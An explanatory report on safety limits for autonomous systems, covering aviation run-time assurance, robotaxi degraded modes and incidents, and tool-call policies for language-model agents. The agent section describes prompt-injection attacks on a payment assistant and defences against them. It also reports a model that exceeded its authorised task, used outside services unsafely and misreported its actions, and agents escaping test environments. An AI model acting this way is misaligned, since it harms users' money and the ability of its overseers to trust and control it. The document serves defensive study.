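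In ASTM's scheme, crossing the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, activates a recovery function, and crossing the outer limit means the whole arrangement has failed. Between the two limits, the recovery function may bring the aircraft back inside the inner limit and return control, or it may keep flying safely without returning control. Designers have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and should set an acceptable rate of false alarms.

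The arrangement protects the aircraft only where a monitor and a recovery function both work. If Rᵢ is the set of conditions in which recovery function i is known to be safe, and Mⱼ the set in which monitor j is known to detect misbehaviour, the coverage is

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

The limits on where a complex function may operate follow directly from what its backup can do. Suppose a drone's monitor works from the ground up to 120 m, but its parachute needs 40 m to open. Together they cover only 40 to 120 m. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers have to close a gap like the one below 40 m with another monitor or recovery function, or forbid the complex function from operating there.

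The established precedent is automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has installed on F-16 fighters. Here the "complex function" is usually the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent. An autopilot then flies an escape manoeuvre, and the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. ASTM notes that engineers have adapted the idea to light aircraft and drones.

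*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) calls the evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation "compelling", citing work on this kind of system. But avoiding the ground suits run-time assurance unusually well. Surveyors can map terrain in advance, the danger has a clear physical definition, and flying away from the ground is nearly always the right response. None of this holds for a learned function that has to recognise whatever is on a runway.

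There is less evidence from learned functions. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes treating a learned component as the complex function in F3269. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a design for an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a conventional recovery function and the pilot as a further backup. They also describe an experimental aircraft that has flown over two decades with a neural network correcting its flight controller and a human safety pilot as the recovery function. They don't report how often the pilot had to intervene, so the flights show that the arrangement is practical but not how much risk it removes.

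### What each pattern demands

Fenn and colleagues compare the older patterns from which run-time assurance developed. Civil aviation grades how rigorously designers must develop a part, from level A, the strictest, to level E. A pattern can let designers develop one part to a less strict level if another part protects against its failures.

| Pattern | Main protection | Demand on the monitor | Demand on the backup |
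|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | None | No monitor, so the learned function has to meet every requirement itself | No backup |
| Active monitor | Against wrong outputs | Has to recognise unsafe outputs, at level A for the most critical functions | No backup, so the aircraft has to manage without the function |
| Parallel backup | Against loss of the function | No separate monitor, so the learned function has to detect its own failures | Has to take over at once, at level A if the learned function is at level C |
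| Monitor and backup combined | Against both | Has to detect failures and choose the moment to switch | Has to be available and safe wherever the learned function operates |

A single channel may be acceptable for a function with minimal safety requirements. Fenn and colleagues consider it unlikely to be acceptable for anything more critical, because engineers have no accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate.

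An active monitor can work well for conventional software, where a simple check of the inputs may show whether the output is valid. But a learned function can fail on inputs that pass every such check. The monitor then has to identify the inputs on which the function performs badly, which makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

The parallel backup has a different weakness, which is that the learned function may not be able to report its own failure. A conventional computer that stops working usually produces no output, which is easy to notice, but a learned function can produce a wrong output with no sign that anything has failed. Designers also have to decide whether the backup should do the whole job or only enough to "limp home", depending on how often they expect to use it.

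Combining the two patterns removes the need for self-diagnosis, but engineers must still choose what to monitor. An input monitor has to detect inputs that the learned function handles badly. An output monitor needs a definition of a safe output, which is hard to give without knowing the aircraft's situation. A separate sensor can check for conditions such as low light if engineers know which conditions cause the learned function to fail.

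### Does the learned part need less assurance?

Sources disagree about how much a monitor and a backup can reduce the rigour required in developing the learned function. ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to developing the complex function by accepted aviation methods. According to Fenn and colleagues, current practice allows a reduction only from level A to level C, and only once in the whole design. It also requires that the monitor detect every failure of the learned function in all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the monitor. They think separating the monitor from the learned function may meet the second requirement, but doubt that anyone can yet show that the first is met.

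The learned controller's quality still matters because it affects how reliable the monitor and backup must be. As a rough calculation, suppose designers can accept one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If the learned controller goes wrong once in 100 hours, the monitor and backup can fail to rescue it at most once in 100,000 times. That limit loosens to once in 1,000 times if the controller goes wrong once in 10,000 hours. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested missed about half of the errors. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

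#### Shared perception

A verified monitor, like a correct safety filter, can still act on a wrong distance. The rover's monitor and neural network use the same three laser distances, so if the scanner misses a glass door, both miss it. An input manager would not catch the error, because a reading of 5 m is plausible.

A separate sensor for the monitor would reduce this risk. Fenn and colleagues report an objection from the designers of a rival architecture, who argue that the monitor should use the main system's sensors because the main system will always have better perception. The objection has some merit, since a crude monitor may raise many false alarms. But the monitor's task is much simpler than the main system's, so a simpler sensor may be enough.

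Sharing software causes a similar problem. Fenn and colleagues point out that if the monitor receives images that the learned function's software has already processed, that software needs the same assurance as the monitor.

#### No verified backup

The pendulum has a good backup controller because its equations are known and engineers have balanced such poles for decades. Many tasks that use machine learning have no working conventional controller, which is why developers turned to learning.

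One exception is a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose designers replaced a large table of manoeuvres with neural networks but kept the table for situations where the networks do badly. Fenn and colleagues observe that such a backup must be correct wherever it might be needed, and that a complete one could do the whole job alone. The networks save memory and power but do not make the system safer.

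*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design that checks the backup's safety during operation, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance and can also be a neural network. However, Jäger and colleagues warn that these checks may take too long on a small onboard computer, and they still require a model of how the machine and its surroundings will behave.

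More often, the backup does something simpler than the task, such as stopping. The rover's backup cannot finish the course, and the parcel van's cannot deliver a parcel. This is acceptable when stopping is safe and a person can help soon after.

#### A backup in the wrong context

A backup controller that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. For example, braking hard is dangerous on a motorway. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses a virtual fence. This protects people on the ground only if the drone comes down before it reaches a populated area.

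A change in the surroundings can also shrink the recoverable region without the monitor detecting it. If wet leaves reduce the delivery robot's braking from 2 to 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, but the monitor still switches to the backup 0.80 m from the kerb. The robot then reaches the kerb at 1.2 m/s, even though the monitor and the backup both work as designed.

A region calculated for the worst surface would make the system switch to the backup far too often on dry ground. Jäger and colleagues propose a region that changes with the context. They divide the possible conditions into ranges and calculate a recoverable region for each at the design stage, because the calculation takes too much computing to do while driving. During operation, the monitor assembles the region for the current conditions from these stored results. It can also choose among several backups, for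 example to recover faster.

They tested the method in simulation and on a real path-following robot, with a learned controller trained to imitate demonstrations. They report that the system stayed safe when they introduced faults. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available. The approach makes the switching rule less cautious without slowing it down, but the stored regions cover only the conditions that the designers included. If grip is not one of them, or the robot cannot measure it, the monitor will use the dry-ground region even on wet leaves.

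## Reducing speed and authority, and ending operation safely

Fog, brake wear and uncertainty in camera readings often increase gradually, and a system's limits can tighten gradually in response. A delivery robot might halve its speed, keep further from people or stop crossing roads long before it has to end its trip. This keeps the robot useful for longer than switching to a backup controller would, but designers must decide how far to tighten each limit and what the robot should do when no restriction is enough.

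### Speed and clear view

A vehicle should be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. Its stopping distance is the same sum of reaction and braking distance that sets how early a boundary warning has to come. With speed v, reaction time t, deceleration a and a clear view of length d, the vehicle can stop in time if

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

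A vehicle that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² can travel at up to about 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) and still stop within a clear view of 20 m. With a clear view of 8 m, the maximum is about 6.2 m/s (22 km/h). Reducing the view by 60% lowers the maximum speed by only 42%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

| Clear view | Stationary obstacle, braking at 4 m/s² | Stationary obstacle, braking at 2 m/s² | Oncoming vehicle, both braking at 4 m/s² |
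|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 16.0 m/s | 11.7 m/s | 10.8 m/s |
| 20 m | 10.8 m/s | 8.0 m/s | 7.2 m/s |
| 8 m | 6.2 m/s | 4.7 m/s | 4.0 m/s |

In the last column, each vehicle has only half the view in which to stop.

For a system with learned perception, d is the distance at which it reliably detects whatever it has to stop for. This can be much shorter than the visibility a fog sensor measures. Suppose the sensor measures 20 m and the car drives at 10.8 m/s, but its camera model detects a pedestrian in dark clothes only at 12 m. The car will still be moving at about 8 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian.

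The car also has to slow down before its view shrinks. If it enters a fog bank at 10.8 m/s and the view drops at once from 20 m to 8 m, it travels about 15 m before it slows to 6.2 m/s. Anything standing in that stretch may come into view too late.

### Modes with fewer functions

A system can also lose authority, meaning the range of things it may do. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise (2024) included a scale of five "degraded states" for faults in the car.

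| State | What has failed | What the car may still do |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless fault that needs maintenance | Work normally until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return to the depot |
| DS3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Part of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the secondary system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
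| DS5 | The whole main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

As the car loses more functions, its final manoeuvre becomes simpler, but the place where it stops may become more dangerous. A car in state DS3 waits at the roadside, while one in state DS5 waits in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it. Both outcomes count as minimal risk conditions because each is the safest the car can still reach.

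This scale covers faults that the car can diagnose in itself. It doesn't cover a robotaxi in working order that meets a flood or misreads a scene, so those situations need other rules.

### Margins that depend on uncertainty

When perception is uncertain, a system can leave a larger margin for error. The National Academies recommend combining cautious actions with further sensing. For example, a car that cannot identify an object at night could turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the car should give it a very large margin.

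Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, describe four ways to turn an estimate of uncertainty into a margin. Their example is a car following another in a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together. Radar measures the gap, and the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula gives the minimum safe distance. The front car's maximum deceleration in that formula depends on the friction between its tyres and the road:

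maximum deceleration = g × μ

where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient. (The car's brakes may set a lower maximum.) A conventional design assumes the highest possible friction, because a leader with good grip stops in the shortest distance. A learned model could instead estimate the actual friction. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, since the follower would then drive too close.

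Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the other values match the earlier RSS example. The model's best estimate of the friction is 0.5, and it also gives the probability that each possible value is too low. The probabilities here are invented.

| Assumed friction | Chance that the true value is higher | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 25 m |
| 0.6 | 5% | 31 m |
| 0.7 | 1% | 36 m |
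| 1.0 | 0% | 45 m |

An uncertainty supervisor receives only the best estimate and its uncertainty. If the designers accept a 1% chance of error, it rejects the estimate of 0.5, substitutes the worst case of 1.0 and keeps the car 45 m back. A safety margin selector receives all the rows, picks the lowest friction whose uncertainty is acceptable, here 0.7, and allows 36 m.

Both patterns have an adaptive version, in which the acceptable uncertainty depends on the situation. A rear-end collision at very low speed does less harm, so the designers might accept a 5% chance of error, and the selector would choose 0.6. Groß and colleagues point out that the car safety standard ISO 26262 restricts this by forbidding designers to divide driving into situations so narrow that each one seems to need only a weak safety requirement.

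If several quantities are uncertain, each gets a share of the acceptable total. With four quantities and a total of 1%, each might get 0.25%, and the supervisor would use worst-case values more often. Some quantities would use only part of their share while others slightly exceeded theirs. To avoid this waste, the system can first combine the uncertainties into a single uncertainty about the minimum distance, then apply the supervisor or selector to the result.

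Fenn and colleagues call the whole group "value overriding" and list its assumptions. A safe worst-case value must exist. Friction has one, but when the unknown is what is on the road ahead, the only safe assumption may be that something is blocking it, so the car has to stop. The uncertainty estimate must also be trustworthy. If the model gives a wrong estimate with high confidence on an unfamiliar surface, the selector will choose too small a margin. The adaptive versions must also judge the situation correctly, which may require the same kind of perception they are meant to make safe.

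A related method, also from the car industry, enlarges the box that a detector draws around an object until the box is certain to contain all of it. Because the box grows equally on both sides, one that covers only the left 70% of a pedestrian's width must become almost twice as wide to cover the rest. Fenn and colleagues point out that the method doesn't help when the detector misses an object, because there is no box to enlarge.

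### Should margins shrink when the risk seems low?

A safety margin selector can reduce margins as well as increase them. In the example, it lets the car drive 9 m closer than the conventional design would. Fenn and colleagues object that this conflicts with the fail-safe principles behind aircraft certification, one of which calls for margins that allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". A margin that covers only the model's estimated uncertainty does not allow for hazards nobody thought of. Designers who reduce the margin would have to show that the aircraft behaves acceptably at every smaller margin, in all foreseeable conditions.

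Fenn and colleagues also warn of "practical drift" in air traffic as a whole. Several small reductions, each made to improve performance, can add up until operations are far riskier than the approved baseline, although everyone still presumes they are safe. The researchers therefore think aviation is unlikely to accept the pattern in its current form, especially for more critical functions.

The argument for smaller margins is that fixed worst-case assumptions can make a system too slow or cautious to be worth using. Groß and colleagues simulated the platoon and concluded that accepting more uncertainty in less risky situations improves performance. A platoon is meant to drive close together, so it would lose much of its purpose if it always kept the worst-case distance.

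Their argument is strongest for quantities like friction, where engineers can compare the estimate with measurements and a wrong value has a limited effect. It is much weaker for unfamiliar inputs, where the uncertainty estimate is itself in doubt. Designers could avoid the aviation objection by letting the selector increase the approved margin but never reduce it. This gives up the gain in performance but still lets the system respond to bad conditions.

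### What to do outside the permitted conditions

Gradual limits cannot cover every situation, so a system also needs a plan for when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues requires developers to define and justify a "minimum risk strategy" for operation outside the domain, and to verify that the system follows it. Detecting the exit is a separate requirement.

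Developers also have to examine every change between four states, defined by whether the system is inside or outside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. Operating autonomously outside the domain carries extra risk and should normally be temporary, and the system should never start operating autonomously there. The guidance gives the example of a ship that steers itself only where the channel is wide enough. It could keep control too long as the channel narrows, or hand over in open water when the crew is not ready.

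When a system leaves its operating domain, returning to it is often the safest strategy. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, and a ship may be able to take a route with wider channels. A car has no control over the weather, so in a snowstorm it has to continue with reduced functions, hand over to a person, or stop somewhere safe.

Continuing to operate after a failure makes sense if the remaining functions do not depend on whatever has failed. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can switch to a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and waits for commands. A robotic underwater vehicle can do something similar, but it must also avoid endangering ships and people while it waits.

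Handing control to a human driver takes time and can go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 90 km/h, the car travels about 875 m in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they get out of practice at the task even though the cases left to them are the difficult ones. They may misunderstand what the system is doing and override it when it is acting safely, or be unsure whether they or the system is in control. Handover is therefore best suited to cases where the system can predict well in advance that it will leave its operating context, such as at the end of a mapped road. The car still needs a way to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond.

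Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, distinguishes systems that can shut down a faulty part at once from those that must lose the function gradually. A car's brakes, for example, can't stop working as soon as a fault appears, but they can weaken slowly while the car tells the driver to reach a safe place within a set time.

The people exposed to the remaining risk usually don't decide how much is acceptable. For a car, the manufacturer's engineers judge how much risk to passengers and other road users is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to record and communicate the basis for that judgement.

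### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition can injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), it stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over while she was still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), and she survived with severe injuries.

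Cruise's filing contains an investigation that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car was not in a degraded state just before the crash. Its sensors first detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, and the software correctly classified her as a pedestrian.

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the severity from factors such as the type of object and which side of the car it had hit, and then chose how to stop. Cruise had added a pull-over manoeuvre so that the car could reach a minimal risk condition by moving out of traffic. This is sensible after a minor knock from another car, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard.

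Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises Exponent's findings. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and misjudged its own position. These mistakes led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent did not single out one root cause because too many events had contributed.

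The collision software cautiously treated any object it could not classify as if it were a person. But the choice of manoeuvre also depended on where the impact had been, and the car misidentified that location. The design relied on accurate information about the car's surroundings immediately after a collision, when that information was least reliable.

A safer rule would be for the car to stay still after any impact that might involve a person, until somebody has checked under and around it, even though this would block a lane. The car would also have to follow this rule automatically, since a remote assistant may be too slow to intervene. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one assistant saw the car "already pulling over", although Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this in an interview.

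California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had not explained the manoeuvre in their first meetings with regulators, but that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead.

### Floods, closed roads and power cuts

Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved Waymo robotaxis. In two of them, a car slowed when it should have stopped and remained stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

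In the other incident, on 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that the water swept the car away and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down helps if it gives the car time to see more or makes a collision less severe, but it does not reduce the depth of the water. A car that cannot establish that a flooded lane is passable therefore has to stop before it.

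Waymo first tightened the conditions under which its cars could operate. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company changed its weather restrictions and maps on the day of the incident. Such limits don't require each car to judge water depth from its sensors, but they also keep cars off roads that turn out to be dry. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) adds that a full remedy was still in development. Waymo also suspended its San Antonio service, the strictest limit an operator can impose.

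Maps help less with temporary closures. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they might enter freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed. A limit based on mapped roads would still permit such a ramp until somebody updated the map. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two further recalls in November, covering all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

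These cases show how the limits can fail but not how often. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week, so such failures affect a tiny share of them. Judging the flood response would require knowing how many flooded roads the cars encountered and how many they avoided, but the recall figures count only vehicles with the affected software.

Stopping can also cause trouble when many vehicles do it at once. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025. Other drivers can usually get around one stationary car, but dozens at neighbouring junctions could hold up an ambulance. An operator therefore has to plan for the whole fleet, for example by sending no new cars into an area without power and guiding those already there to side streets before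 they stop.

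## Limiting software agents to their assigned task

A software agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, send an email or transfer money. A language model chooses each tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient and the amount, and an ordinary program carries out the call. That program can check the call first and refuse it. Like a shield for a robot's physical actions, this check doesn't depend on how the model made its choice.

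Whether to permit a call depends on the task, the user's authority, the data the agent has read so far and the system it is changing. An agent should be able to transfer €480 if the user asked it to pay a bill for that amount, but not if the user asked it to summarize the inbox. An employee may have authority to pay small bills but not large ones. A file from a stranger may contain instructions meant for the agent. A command that is harmless in a test copy of the accounts can do damage in the real ones. The limit has the same four parts as any other context limit. Its rule is a set of permitted calls and arguments, and its response is usually an error message.

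Suppose a user gives an office assistant a file containing a €480 invoice from a supplier called Acme and writes "Pay this invoice". In one attack, someone hides an instruction in the file to send another €2,000 to a stranger's account. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the model reads. In a second attack, someone replaces Acme's account number with their own, without adding any instruction.

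### Why the model's own restraint is not enough

The simplest limit is to tell the model to do only what the user asked. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested how four language models used their access to real tools when attackers tried to misdirect them. On average, the attacks succeeded in about 91% of cases when the agent chose one step at a time and 79% when it planned first. More capable models tended to be easier to misdirect, because they are better at following complex instructions.

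Some newer agents are better at resisting planted instructions. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a pilot test in which an undefended agent read a planted instruction in 20 runs and never followed it. The attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, and an attacker can try many times.

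An agent can also exceed its task without being attacked. After internal tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. It tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

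Limiting agents is difficult partly because users want them to be persistent. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. If the payment to Acme fails because the current account is short of money, a persistent assistant might get the invoice paid by moving money out of the user's savings, a transfer the user never authorised. Jain describes a tendency but gives no failure rate. However, OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing the model, so its decision to pause the release suggests that the problem was serious.

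A check outside the model works even if the model attempts actions it shouldn't take. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) tested attacks that make an agent use access rights it shouldn't have. The attacks succeeded in 99.5% of attempts without a policy check and in none with one, although the tools were mock-ups. Such a check has to cover every route to outside systems. Digital Trends reports that in 2026 agents reached outside systems through gaps in test environments.

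### Read-only and write-limited roles

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that help to run networks and cloud services. They describe each level of autonomy k as

Aₖ = (Rₖ, Wₖ, Gₖ)

where R is the set of tools that only read, W the set of tools that can change something, and G the set of checks that the agent cannot bypass. (The letters are simplified here.) They also separate drafting a change from applying it.

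At the lowest level, the office assistant can read the invoice and report what the user owes. At the next level, it can prepare a payment for the user to approve. At the highest level, it can pay by itself, subject to checks such as a limit of €500 per payment. Neither attack can move money at the lowest level, though the assistant may give the thief's account number to a user who then sends the payment there. At the highest level, the €500 limit stops the €2,000 transfer but not the redirected €480. An attacker who knows the limit can also ask for several smaller transfers.

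The checks on changes to a live network can include trying the change on a small part of the network first and undoing it automatically if something goes wrong. A bank transfer is harder to undo. Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change a system's configuration or run without a person in the loop.

An agent's role also has to reflect who is asking. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a furniture shop's chatbot that a customer could trick into returning somebody else's order. The shop can prevent this by blocking the chatbot's access to all other customers' data for the whole session, whatever the customer types.

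Asking the user to approve each action is not fully reliable. Tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has hidden in an email using non-printing characters. Read-only access also has risks, because an agent can leak information through the web addresses it opens.

### Fixing the plan before reading the file

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, nothing in that material should be able to trigger a consequential action. They apply the patterns to ten case studies and accept that the resulting agents can do less than general-purpose ones.

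The strictest pattern gives the model a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. The menu might include "pay the latest invoice from a registered supplier to the account on file". The model chooses this action without reading the invoice, so text hidden in the invoice cannot affect the choice. But the assistant can take only the actions its developers foresaw.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the assistant commits to a list of calls before it opens the file. Here, the calls are to read the file and then make one payment. The hidden text cannot add a second payment, but it can still change the recipient or amount of the planned payment because the assistant takes both from the file.

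The dual LLM pattern uses two language models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the invoice and stores the account number and amount under labels such as "value 1" and "value 2". A privileged model, which has tools but never sees the invoice, issues a command to pay value 2 to value 1, and ordinary software fills in the numbers. Instructions in the invoice therefore never reach the model that can pay. However, if value 1 is a thief's account number instead of Acme's, the software will still fill it in.

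Another pattern has the model write a short program that makes the calls, which allows more complicated plans. Alternatively, an assistant asked to find and forward all of this month's invoices can give each file to a separate model that answers only yes or no. A malicious file can then cause itself to be forwarded, but it cannot affect whether the others are. The sixth pattern removes the user's message before the assistant writes its answer, which helps when the user is the attacker.

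A fixed plan may omit something the task turns out to need. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* derived a plan from each user's request alone and checked every call against it. This cut the attack success rate by about 93% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. But at least 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. AgentDojo's own filter, which has a model choose the necessary tools in advance, let 6.5% of attacks succeed with no loss of completed tasks, so it is a strong and simpler alternative to the more elaborate checks.

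### A policy for a single request

A list of permitted tools can let an agent make payments but cannot restrict whom it pays. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy engine, developed mainly at Google, that also limits the order and arguments of tool calls. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that request. This model has no access to emails, files or web pages at this stage, so an attacker cannot influence it through them.

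For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first. The payment must go to Acme, and its amount must match the list. The engine records the result of each call and checks later calls against it. If the list shows €480, a payment of €2,000 fails the check. A policy that permits only one payment also blocks a second one.

Whether this catches the altered account number depends on the tool. A tool that pays registered suppliers by name takes the number from the company's records, so the false one on the invoice has no effect. A tool that accepts any account number needs a further rule about where the number may come from.

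For some requests, the necessary steps aren't known in advance. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my to-do list", the first policy permits only reading the list. Once the agent has read it, the policy-writing model adds rules for the tasks it contains. This restricts the agent more than permitting everything after the first step would, but anyone who can edit the list can still expand the agent's permissions by adding tasks.

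Other conditions, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document, are too vague to program. For these, the engine can ask a language model a yes-or-no question. An attacker might cause this model to answer wrongly, but its answer can only narrow what the other rules permit.

### Tracking where the account number came from

A policy derived only from a request cannot restrict a payment to the correct account if the request doesn't give the account number. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes rules for each request, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred while the agent was handling one of two requests to pay a bill. Neither request gave the recipient's account number, so the rules had nothing to check the attacker's number against.

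Their own system turns an organisation's written policy into fixed rules. Its banking rules permit a transfer only if the user has named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account's transaction history. The system takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so a hijacked agent's claim that the user has approved a payment has no effect.

In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in a file. The file also contained a message, written as if by the user, with instructions to transfer money to another account. The agent tried to send $50 there, but the system blocked the transfer because the account appeared in neither the user's messages nor the history. The same rule would stop both attacks on the Acme invoice.

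The rule would also stop a genuine first payment to Acme, since that account number appears only in the invoice. In a test by Yu and colleagues, the system refused both the real bill and the attacker's transfer. Because the rule cannot distinguish a new supplier from a thief, the user would have to supply the number, ideally after checking it with Acme by another route.

The history is not entirely safe either. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed a planted instruction to pay someone who was already in the history. An attacker could also send the user a small sum to become a known account. Counting only accounts the user has paid before would make this harder.

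Information-flow control applies the same idea more generally. It labels data by source and restricts where data from untrusted sources may go. Tiffany and colleagues note that these systems usually approve any action that untrusted data has not influenced, so they don't stop the agent's own mistakes. The systems also need someone to label the sources.

### Attacks stopped, tasks completed and time added

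The figures below come from two research groups that measured attack success differently. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controls the agent and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal, so without a policy every attack succeeds by definition. Yu and colleagues counted how often attacks worked on a real agent. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the attacks misuse tools that the task needs.

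| Limit | Test | Attack success without and with it | Effect on harmless tasks | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools (Tiffany and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 100%; 13–17% | 0 to 2 fewer of 97 completed | 18–23 s to write each list |
| Sapien policy | AgentDojo | 100%; 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 completed | 43–100 s to write each policy |
| List of tools (Tiffany and colleagues) | Toolathlon | 100%; 68% | Fewer completed than with Sapien | 28 s to write each list |
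| Sapien policy | Toolathlon | 100%; 35% | Success rate within 4% of the unrestricted agent's | 148 s to write each policy |
| Progent (Yu and colleagues) | AgentDojo banking | 46.5%; 5.6% | Completion falls from 79.2% to 62.5% | Model calls during each task |
| NOMOS rules | AgentDojo banking | 46.5%; 0% | Completion falls from 79.2% to 70.8% | Microseconds per call |

Sapien's extra rules matter most when the attacker needs the same tools as the user, as with the invoice. A list of allowed tools has to include the payment tool, so it cannot distinguish a payment to Acme from one to a thief. Most of the attacks that Sapien let through were in the content of a permitted action, such as the wording of a file or message, which a fixed rule can hardly judge.

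Sapien's checks are fast, but writing the policy is slow. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time.

The banking result for NOMOS calls for some caution because Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves and have not released the system's code. The drop in completed tasks is also small enough to be chance. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, by contrast, completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because Slack users routinely ask the agent to write to people or open links that it finds in messages, and the rule blocks this. Yu and colleagues also cite results for CaMeL, a system in which the model writes its program before it reads untrusted data. Its completion rate was 3 to 32 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's, depending on the model.

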